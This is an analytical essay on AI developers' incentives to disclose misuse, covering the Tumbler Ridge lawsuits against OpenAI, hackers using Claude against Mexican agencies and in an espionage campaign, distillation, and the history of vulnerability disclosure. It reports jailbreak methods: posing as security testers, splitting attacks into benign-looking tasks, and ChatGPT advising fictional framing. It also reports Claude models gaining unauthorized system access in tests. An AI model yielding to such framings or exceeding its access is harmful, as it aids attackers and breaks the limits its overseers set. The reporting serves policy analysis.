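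OpenAI replied to Solomon two days after the meeting. Its vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote that the company had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The Next Web (2026) points out that these changes are voluntary and that OpenAI can reverse them at any time.

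The letter says OpenAI made some of the changes "several months ago", which seems to be before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have caught the case by rechecking accounts it had banned under the old criteria, but the letter doesn't mention any such check. The timing also matters in court, because the federal rule on later repairs wouldn't cover any change OpenAI made before February 10.

### The lawsuits

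In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. The province's chief coroner had already ordered an inquest that will examine AI's role, as JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported.

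The families of seven victims also sued OpenAI and Altman that month, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding the attack. On September 2, thirty people who had been at the school filed similar lawsuits. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) quotes the premier as saying the new lawsuits resulted from OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation.

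The September lawsuits added an accusation about motive. The plaintiffs allege that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators who wanted to call the police, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision and denied that public relations played any role. No court has decided who is right, but a jury would probably judge a decision to protect the company's image much more harshly than an honest mistake about risk.

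British Columbia filed its own lawsuit on September 21. It wants OpenAI to help pay for the town's recovery, including a new school and mental health care, and to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province's claim that OpenAI's leaders overruled safety staff relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal.

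OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argue that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Canadian courts have capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, so moving the cases could save OpenAI a lot of money even if it lost.

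OpenAI also tried to keep the shooter's conversations secret, but the first leaks made it harder to keep the rest private. On December 3, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of most of the conversations on December 8, but held back those about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found a "blanket" request for secrecy especially inappropriate because the media had already made many of the conversations public. That autumn, Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional.

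### The theft of Mexican government data

In December 2025, an unknown hacker began using Claude to break into Mexican government networks. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, later found that the hacker had stolen about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the hacker claimed to be looking for security flaws to earn a reward, which many organizations offer. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, because honest testers document their work. The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, and Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks.

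Gambit found the attack by chance while testing new ways to monitor hackers online. The evidence, which included long conversations with Claude, was readable by anyone. A more careful hacker might have left nothing to find.

Gambit published first, in a blog post on February 24, 2026, and released a technical report on April 10, according to Live Science. Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. This suggests that Gambit alerted Anthropic, although Anthropic may already have noticed some of the accounts. Anthropic also said that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that could disrupt such misuse.

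The hacker also used ChatGPT. OpenAI said that its models had refused to help, but Gambit says that ChatGPT advised the hacker on how to move through the networks and how likely detection was. If OpenAI had been the only source, readers would have heard only about the refusals.

Gambit had an incentive to dramatize its findings, since it announced $61 million in funding along with the research. Some of the alleged victims also dispute those findings. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had got into its systems.

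Anthropic doesn't appear to have faced a lawsuit over the theft. Nobody died, and an agency that denies it was breached would have difficulty suing over the breach. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic knew about the hacker and chose to do nothing, which is the central accusation against OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge case. The consequences of exposure seem to depend heavily on how bad the harm was and whether anyone can prove the developer knew about the misuse.

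Anthropic did lose control of how the public heard the story. In November 2025, when it disclosed an espionage campaign by suspected Chinese state hackers, it could present the campaign as one it had disrupted. In February, Gambit chose which details to publish, and Anthropic could only respond.

### Failing to publish and failing to warn

The Tumbler Ridge victims are suing OpenAI because it didn't call the police, so the case doesn't prove that developers should publish more misuse reports.

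If OpenAI had published a report in autumn 2025 about an unnamed user it had banned over scenarios of gun violence, the RCMP couldn't have identified Van Rootselaar from it. The report would have protected nobody at the school, and it would have given the victims' lawyers a public admission that OpenAI had seen signs of danger. A private call to the police might have helped, and the public wouldn't have heard about it.

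The law also treats warnings and publication differently. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them or the police. The Tumbler Ridge victims could argue that OpenAI was in a similar position, and OpenAI could reply that it isn't a therapist. Even if the victims won that argument, their win wouldn't create a duty to tell the general public about misuse.

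A hack is different because a private warning and a public report can both help. If a developer discovers a hacker inside a tax authority's network, a warning lets the authority shut the hacker out. A report can help other agencies check for the same methods, but it may come months too late for the tax authority.

OpenAI's silence at the February 11 meeting is harder to classify. Disclosure could no longer have helped the victims, and a company might reasonably want to speak to the police first. But the silence made OpenAI look evasive once the Journal's story appeared. Telling the officials that day would probably have spared the company some anger, though not the lawsuits, which are mainly about its decision in June.

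Tumbler Ridge therefore gives developers a strong reason to warn the police but only a weak reason to publish. OpenAI's response is consistent with this, since most of the commitments in O'Leary's letter concern reports to the police, support for distressed users, and detection. The only commitment on openness is to keep analyzing how transparent OpenAI should be about its reports to the police.

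The case also gives developers more reason to investigate less deeply, since much of the evidence against OpenAI exists because its employees read the conversations and argued about them.

### Who else can reveal misuse

A developer that stays silent has to consider several groups of people who might expose a case.

| Who reveals it | What they tend to reveal | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
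| Victims | Abuse by someone they know, and intrusions into their own systems | Whether a stranger used a model, and which one |
| Security firms | Break-ins, malware and records that hackers leave exposed | Careful hackers, and planning that touches no network |
| Other developers | Operations that use several models or platforms | Users who stay with one company |
| Police and courts | What a suspect asked a model before a crime | Unsolved crimes, abandoned plans and sealed records |
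| Journalists | Cases with deaths, well-known companies or willing sources | Routine fraud, and cases in places few reporters cover |
| Employees | What the company knew and what it decided | Misuse that the company never detected |

Outsiders can reveal misuse without naming the developer whose model was used. In February 2026, Amazon's researchers reported that hackers had used AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries. Claims Journal called the tools "widely available" in its coverage but didn't name them, so the disclosure would have done little harm to a developer whose model had been used.

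Police are more likely to identify the model, because they can search a suspect's devices. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas announced that a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the city's Trump hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Bond reports that Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Both investigations began with an attack, and police would rarely have a reason to search the devices of someone who planned a crime and then gave up.

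Employees are probably the most dangerous source for a developer, because they can show that it knew about the misuse. In the Tumbler Ridge case, one source also led to another. People who knew about the debate at OpenAI spoke to the Journal, its story led ministers to make demands, and British Columbia's lawyers then used the whistleblowers' claims in court.

Whether misuse comes out depends as much on the kind of misuse as on who is looking. Outsiders can often find an influence operation's public posts, or stolen data that turns up for sale or in a ransom demand. But someone who asks a model about poisons or potential targets may leave no record outside the developer's servers. If Van Rootselaar had never attacked anyone, the public would probably never have heard about her account.

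### Does silence cost more than disclosure?

Supporters of disclosure can argue that a company should reveal bad news before somebody else does. They can point to OpenAI, which faced 38 lawsuits, the threat of legislation and months of bad press over Tumbler Ridge. The argument's weakness is that it relies on cases that came out, because nobody outside a company can count the ones it kept quiet.

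In the illustrative threshold used earlier, publishing a case of misuse costs $8 million and exposure after silence costs $40 million. If a developer withholds 100 cases and five come out, silence costs $200 million in total, while publishing all 100 would have cost $800 million. Anyone who studied only the five exposed cases would wrongly conclude that silence was five times as expensive as publishing. If 30 cases had come out, silence would have cost $1.2 billion and publishing would have been cheaper.

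Nobody outside the developers knows the real share, and even they don't fully know it, because a case can stay hidden for months before it comes out, as this one did. Data breaches offer older evidence, including stock prices after companies withheld news of attacks and the prosecution of Uber's former security chief, but comparable figures for AI misuse don't seem to exist.

The share of misuse that becomes public without the developer disclosing it is probably small. Developers ban hundreds of thousands of accounts, and outsiders have exposed only a few serious cases. Most of those bans were for minor violations, so the share must be higher for serious misuse, but it would have to be many times higher before disclosure served a purely selfish developer better than silence.

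Misuse is most likely to come out after a death or a large theft, when the developer also has the most to lose. When OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, it couldn't know that hers would be one of those cases. A developer that considers only the typical banned account will therefore underestimate how much staying silent could damage it. But publishing wouldn't prevent most of that damage if, as at Tumbler Ridge, the main accusation was that the company had failed to warn the police.

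## Do misuse reports help or hurt a developer's reputation and business?

Misuse reports seem to help a developer with lawmakers and probably with some business customers, but they annoy security researchers who expect more technical detail. Most of the evidence is what people said about the reports, which doesn't reliably show what they bought. The best-documented reaction was to Anthropic's November 2025 report on a suspected Chinese espionage campaign.

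### What Anthropic claimed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

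The hackers told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

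The report also describes Claude's mistakes. Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

### How the press and Congress reacted

Some coverage made the attack sound worse than Anthropic's account did. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* stated that the hackers used Claude to breach at least 30 organizations, but Anthropic had said they targeted about 30 and breached a handful. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* described about 30 US targets, although Anthropic had described targets in several countries. A developer that publishes a serious case has to expect errors like these, which tend to make its product look more dangerous.

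CyberScoop was more skeptical of Claude's autonomy than Anthropic's report was. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the site that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that building it was the hardest part of the operation. He thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

On November 26, the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. According to CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign*, the committee commended Anthropic in its letter for disclosing the campaign. The members wrote that state hackers could now carry out such campaigns "even when providers maintain strong safeguards and respond rapidly to signs of misuse". This was a favorable description of a case in which Anthropic's safeguards had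 failed for a while. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) reported that the committee also invited the heads of Google Cloud and Quantum Xchange, a security company, so it wasn't singling out Anthropic.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified on December 17. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reported that members focused on Anthropic's report. The official record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025), lists a written follow-up question for Graham from Representative James Walkinshaw, who also sent questions to the other three witnesses.

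After The Wall Street Journal revealed what OpenAI had known about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Canadian ministers treated the company much more harshly than Anthropic was treated after it disclosed the espionage campaign. Anthropic's openness probably explains part of the difference. But eight people were murdered in Tumbler Ridge, and nobody is known to have died because of the espionage campaign.

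### Was it marketing?

Several security experts thought Anthropic's report was advertising. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called it a "marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much help from models that often refuse other people's requests. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* adds that some researchers suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what AI can do or of stoking fears about China.

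Part of the report reads like a sales pitch. In it, Anthropic argues that developers should keep releasing models that can be used this way because the same abilities make Claude crucial for defense, and mentions that its own investigators used Claude extensively on the case. But a company that only wanted to advertise Claude would have little reason to mention that the model makes up passwords and claims to have stolen them.

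Others accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would hurt its competitors. Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher AI rules. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to him that Anthropic was using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* notes that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has also accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favorable regulation. Sacks made that accusation in October, before the report came out, so some of the hostility came from an older argument about AI policy.

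The report gives only limited support to LeCun's accusation. It calls for sharing information about threats, better detection and stronger safeguards, but doesn't propose restricting open-weight models. The hackers had also used a closed model, which weakens the argument that closed models are safer. Still, Anthropic could detect these hackers only because it hosted Claude, and a legislator might conclude that models nobody can monitor are riskier. That would help Anthropic and hurt Meta, which employed LeCun, so both companies had a stake in how people read the report.

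*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from the technology research and advisory company Forrester, accepts that misuse reports are marketing but defends them. It argues that only developers can see this kind of misuse, so the public would have no evidence of it without their reports. It also argues that security experts are being unfair, because they have complained for years about companies that hide breaches and now dismiss companies that volunteer bad news. Security teams that treat the reports as hype may miss useful warnings.

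Forrester has a good point that a self-interested report can still be valuable. But Forrester sells advice to companies that worry about these threats, and its argument doesn't help anyone check whether a particular report is accurate.

### The missing indicators

Security researchers also complained that the report gave them little they could act on, a problem Anthropic could have done more about. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise and described techniques that existing tools already detect. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop.

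The computer scientist Toby Murray pointed out in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that, without indicators, other organizations couldn't tell whether the same hackers had attacked them. He contrasted the report with a recent warning about Chinese espionage from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators.

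Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know more about what the AI had contributed. She asked for details such as prompts, code samples and failures, and wondered how much of the work standard tools could have done.

Klein told CyberScoop in response that Anthropic had given indicators to technology companies, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements, but didn't want to release them to the public.

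Private sharing is a reasonable answer to part of the complaint. A large security company that receives an indicator can build it into products that protect thousands of customers. Anthropic had also notified affected organizations where it thought that appropriate. Public indicators might have been less useful than usual in this case, because the hackers relied mostly on open-source testing tools, whose fingerprints would also match honest testers, though server addresses would have been more distinctive. But private sharing doesn't help defenders outside the arrangement, and it leaves outside researchers unable to verify what Anthropic published.

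A developer may keep a report vague to avoid helping plaintiffs' lawyers and hackers, but critics may then say the report is only marketing.

Anthropic's September 2026 report partly answers its critics. It includes a sample of the web addresses in a French agency's network of fake news sites, which outsiders can look up. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, mentions that the report also reproduces snippets of malicious code and prompts, which is close to what Easterly had asked for. Such snippets help researchers judge what the model contributed. They are less helpful to a company checking whether the same hackers got into its network, and a list of fake news sites doesn't help with that at all. Publishing more about other cases also hasn't made the November 2025 report any easier to check.

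### "Blocked" or "misused"?

The same September report produced headlines with opposite emphases. The Associated Press wrote in its headline that Anthropic had "blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons". The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, mentioned only the misuse, and the detection came up in the opening paragraph. Two headlines are too few to show how the press as a whole covered the report, but they show that a developer can't count on either emphasis.

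The word "blocked" overstates what Anthropic did. Its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that might have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous, but banning the consultant in Mali did nothing to stop the surveillance platform built with Claude.

The favorable version appeared again more than six weeks later, when Anthropic published its share prospectus. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) described the September disclosure as one about efforts that Anthropic had blocked. The article was about the dangers of investing in the company, so the reporter might easily have chosen the less flattering version.

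The timing of a report also affects its reception. Two days before Anthropic published, one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, announced that he was resigning because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press discussed his resignation and the planned share sale in the same story as the misuse cases.

### What a developer can gain

Forrester argues that lack of trust is a major obstacle to selling AI to businesses. A misuse report shows customers that the developer noticed a problem, stopped it and added safeguards. This should help Anthropic more than most developers because, as Ortutay notes, it courts business customers by emphasizing safety. The argument is plausible, but Forrester doesn't provide sales figures or name a customer that chose a supplier for this reason.

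Government customers don't necessarily reward a developer for catching spies. In February 2026, two months after the hearing, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute wasn't about misuse reports, but any goodwill the reports had earned in Washington didn't prevent it.

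Reports might also help developers recruit. Investigators may prefer an employer that lets them publish their work, and people who worry about AI may prefer one that admits to problems. The evidence for this is thin. Coxon's complaint was about the race to build superintelligence, and catching more scammers wouldn't have addressed it.

Disclosure more clearly helps a developer in policy debates. The letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) cites Anthropic's "central role" in detecting and disrupting the campaign, and relies on Anthropic's report to describe what happened. Graham then got to explain the problem to legislators who might write rules about it. A company that kept quiet about a similar campaign would not get that opportunity, though it would also avoid their questions.

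Publishing can also put pressure on rivals. Forrester overstates how common openness about misuse is when it calls it a baseline expectation for responsible AI companies, since xAI and several other large developers don't appear to have published anything. But a developer that already publishes has a selfish reason to want the claim to become true, because if all its competitors reported misuse, its own reports would no longer make it look unusually attractive to criminals.

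### Reports about copying

Disclosure best fits a developer's commercial interests when the misuse is distillation. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic traced more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's.

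Over one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is about 56 requests per account, or five or six a day, which could pass for ordinary chatbot use. Catching this would require comparing thousands of accounts, so the disclosure makes Anthropic's investigators look skilled. It also implies that Claude is worth copying.

A developer that discloses a scam admits that its model helped to hurt someone. When it discloses distillation, it mainly reports harm to itself, so it has much less reason to fear a lawsuit from victims. The accusation also damages competitors. A business choosing between Claude and a cheaper Kimi model may reconsider Kimi if Moonshot was passing customers' requests to another company without telling them. Some of the forwarded requests contained sensitive data, including working login details connected to a Russian defense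 agency.

Anthropic has a policy interest too, because it has long supported strict controls on exports of AI chips to China. If Chinese labs owe part of their progress to copying, their success is weaker evidence that the controls have failed. Anthropic also had allies in government. Two days before Anthropic published, US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, and Beijing rejected their claims.

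Anthropic's figures may still be accurate. Secretly forwarding customers' private requests would be a real harm, and the people affected would want to know. The agencies' advisory also gives the accusations some support, although the agencies may have relied partly on information from American developers. The commercial motive matters more to the question of which cases a developer chooses to publish. If a developer would publish a distillation case even for purely selfish reasons, publishing one is little evidence that it would also publish a case that embarrassed it.

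### Looking worse than silent rivals

*AI Safety is a Market Failure*, the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution's response to Anthropic's November 2025 report, argues that a company that discloses misuse risks a lower valuation, a damaged reputation and more attention from regulators, "while its silent competitors go unpunished". It asserts that markets have historically punished such disclosures but cites no data on AI companies. The committee's commendation is an example of the opposite.

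A developer that discloses misuse can still look worse than rivals that stay silent. A search for news of criminals using Claude will find dozens of cases in Anthropic's own words, while the results of the same search for Grok would depend on what victims, police and journalists happened to discover. Anthropic tried to address this in November 2025 by writing that it could see only how Claude was used, but that the case it was reporting probably reflected how hackers use all the leading models. That is likely true, but headlines are too short to include it.

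Expert readers may draw a different conclusion. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she wouldn't expect Chinese state hackers to choose Claude, because Anthropic and OpenAI have strong investigators and were likely to catch them. She wondered if the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That theory is speculative, but if she's right, publishing has another drawback, because it gives some attackers the publicity they wanted.

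A misuse report also reminds honest customers that the developer can examine their conversations, which may reassure some businesses but not others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists data retention problems with Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, among the reasons the company struggled against its rivals in the third quarter of 2026. This suggests that some customers care a lot about what a developer keeps, although those problems weren't about misuse reports.

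### What the prospectus warns about

Anthropic had to tell investors what might hurt its business when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in its 335-page prospectus, released on October 26, 2026, compared with 38 pages out of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

The prospectus warns that Anthropic would suffer if criminals caused damage with its models, or "if our model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse". In this warning, the misuse itself harms the company, no matter who reveals it. Nolan quotes another passage saying that bad actors "have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" using AI.

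Anthropic also told investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It listed possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It nevertheless expects to keep speaking out on policy. These risks come from Anthropic's politics, of which misuse reports are at most a small part. So does the "significant reputational harm" that the company thinks its dispute with the Pentagon could cause.

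Anthropic has a reason to care about misuse of its rivals' models. It told investors that a serious safety incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. If that is right, a rival that doesn't disclose misuse makes Anthropic look worse by comparison and may also leave it facing a scandal it had no chance to prepare for.

Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so they include many things that are unlikely to happen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called this prospectus "unusually candid", but Mowshowitz thought it played down both the dangers of AI and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, to sound as normal as possible. Mills also pointed out that four Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during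 tests. These incidents were not misuse, but an investor worried about Anthropic's reputation may not make that distinction. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst warned that such failures could damage businesses' trust in a company whose brand depends on safety.

### After the share sale

The Takshashila Institution asked whether Anthropic's incentives would change if it were a listed company. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), but outside shareholders have unusually little power over it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organized by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to ordinary shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose most of the directors. Shareholders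 who disliked misuse reports would therefore find it hard to stop them. Anthropic's managers still have reasons to care about the share price, since they and their staff own shares.

A stock market listing also gives a developer a legal reason to disclose misuse. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company for telling them that its risks hadn't materially changed, when it already knew of a flaw that had exposed users' data. A listed developer that described serious misuse as only a possibility after finding a major case could face a similar claim. Small cases probably wouldn't matter enough to investors to support a claim.

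Anthropic's share price can't yet show much about how investors react to misuse reports, because all of the company's reports described here came out before its shares were trading. Economists usually measure such reactions with an event study, in which they look for abnormal movements in a company's share price around the date of some news. Mowshowitz notes that prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% in Anthropic's value after news of its third-quarter revenue, so a researcher could look for a similar movement in those markets on September 10, the day of the last report. But Coxon's resignation and the advisory on distillation came the same week, so the report's effect would be hard to isolate.

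Sales figures are slightly more informative. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz considered this disappointing by Anthropic's standards, but he blamed competition from OpenAI, unpopular models and data retention, not misuse. The September report evidently didn't cause customers to immediately leave in large numbers. But it came out only 20 days before the quarter ended, and large companies usually take longer than that to change suppliers.

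## What does the disclosure of software vulnerabilities show?

Software companies have disclosed flaws in their own products for decades, so researchers can measure how disclosure affected their share prices and the speed of their repairs. Thirty years ago, many software companies ignored people who reported flaws, and some threatened to sue them. Today, Microsoft releases fixes on the second Tuesday of each month and lists the flaws they repair, often dozens at a time, and few customers think worse of the company for it.

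### From secrecy to deadlines

In 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm knocked thousands of computers offline, the US Defense Department funded a response team, now called CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. The team took reports of software flaws and passed them to the companies responsible. In its early years it usually kept the details confidential until a fix was ready, and a company that didn't want to write one could take as long as it liked.

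Some researchers lost patience and published what they found, a practice that became known as full disclosure. From 1993 many used Bugtraq, a public mailing list, and some included working code for exploiting the flaws. Critics predicted this would arm criminals and bring chaos, but an article from the computing association USENIX (1999) pointed out that six years had passed without the internet collapsing. Publishing also helped the researchers. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), describe how hackers in the 1990s used full disclosure to establish themselves as experts whom companies could trust and hire.

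The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a “Damned Good Idea”* (2007), explained why private reports so often failed to get flaws fixed. A flaw hurts the people who use the software much more than the company that sells it, so the company treats it mainly as a public relations problem. Publishing the flaw makes that problem worse, which gives the company a reason to fix it. A Microsoft blogger disagreed in *Attackers vuln finders and exploits it just aint fair* (2007), writing that a responsible vendor would also fix a flaw that was reported quietly. That may have been true of Microsoft by then, but anyone who reported a flaw to Microsoft could also have published it, so it's hard to know how the company would have behaved without that pressure.

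Software vendors resisted the disclosure of flaws for years. In 2001 the manager of Microsoft's security response center called publishing flaws "information anarchy", as Schneier recounted in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). In 2005 Michael Lynn quit his job to give a conference talk about a flaw in Cisco's routers. Cisco and his former employer sued him, and he agreed not to discuss the flaw again. The website *Security Research Threats* collects similar cases and warns researchers that bad publicity about a product's security may provoke legal threats or a call to the police.

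The two sides gradually settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC announced in 2000 that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a fix. *Oracle and “Responsible Disclosure”* (Schneier, 2018) describes the arrangement as a tacit agreement that researchers hold back their findings, and vendors fix flaws quickly and don't harass researchers. Schneier wrote about it because it had just broken down when a researcher published an unpatched flaw in an Oracle product, citing the company's record of ignoring reports and harassing the people who made them.

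Google made the deadline stricter and more predictable. In 2014 it set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including products made by Google's competitors. A vendor generally gets 90 days to release a fix, and if it misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details anyway. By Google's count in 2019, vendors had met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws the team had reported. In 2021 vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw, down from about 80 in 2018.

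Other institutions made reporting easier. Since 1999, a shared catalogue called CVE has given each publicly known flaw its own number, so vendors, customers and newspapers can be sure they mean the same one. Netscape offered rewards for reports of flaws in its browser as early as 1995, and such bug bounties became common after Google and Microsoft adopted them in the 2010s.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet isn't covered. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and it doesn't protect a company that reports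 on itself.

### Does publicity speed up repairs?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested Schneier's claim. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the website that hosted Bugtraq, for flaws reported in the early 2000s. For each flaw, they looked at when the vendor learned of it, when it became public and when the vendor released a patch. They estimated the effect of publication on the chance that a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch would release one at any given moment.

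Publication raised a vendor's chance of releasing a patch on any given day nearly two and a half times. A 2% chance while the flaw was secret, for example, would rise to about 5% after publication, and the average wait would fall from 50 days to 20. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and they responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had published the flaw.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted the data on how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and the unadjusted curves didn't support the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. This result and Arora and colleagues' could both be right. If finders tended to keep the worst flaws private, and vendors patched those first, private flaws would appear to get patched faster even if publicity helped. Arora and colleagues adjusted for severity, but finders chose which flaws to publish, and no adjustment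 can fully remove the effect of that choice.

Publishing more detail about a flaw doesn't always help. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had used. When someone released attack code before a patch existed, criminals got a head start, and companies were no quicker to fix the problem. This study looked at the security of companies' networks, whereas Arora and colleagues looked at vendors writing patches, so publicity might speed up vendors but not their customers.

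Applied to AI misuse, Arora and colleagues' result is evidence about what a developer does after someone else exposes a problem. OpenAI's promises to the Canadian government after the Tumbler Ridge story fit this pattern, although the company says it had made some of the changes months earlier. The study can't show that vendors who publish their own findings fix flaws faster or gain anything from doing so. A vendor that discovers a flaw itself can fix it before telling anyone, in which case publicity can't speed up the fix.

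### What happened to share prices

*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) is an event study of 147 announcements about 18 software companies. On average, a company lost about 0.6% of its market value on the day of an announcement, after adjusting for movements in the wider market.

Share prices fell more for smaller companies, companies with strong competitors and companies whose flaws were severe. They also fell more when no patch was ready, which gives a vendor a reason to finish a repair before announcing the problem. AI developers have usually taken a similar step before they report misuse, by banning the accounts involved. But Telang and Wattal reported in an earlier version of the paper that investors punished a vendor about equally whether it or an outsider had discovered the flaw, which suggests that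 vendors got no visible credit for finding their own mistakes.

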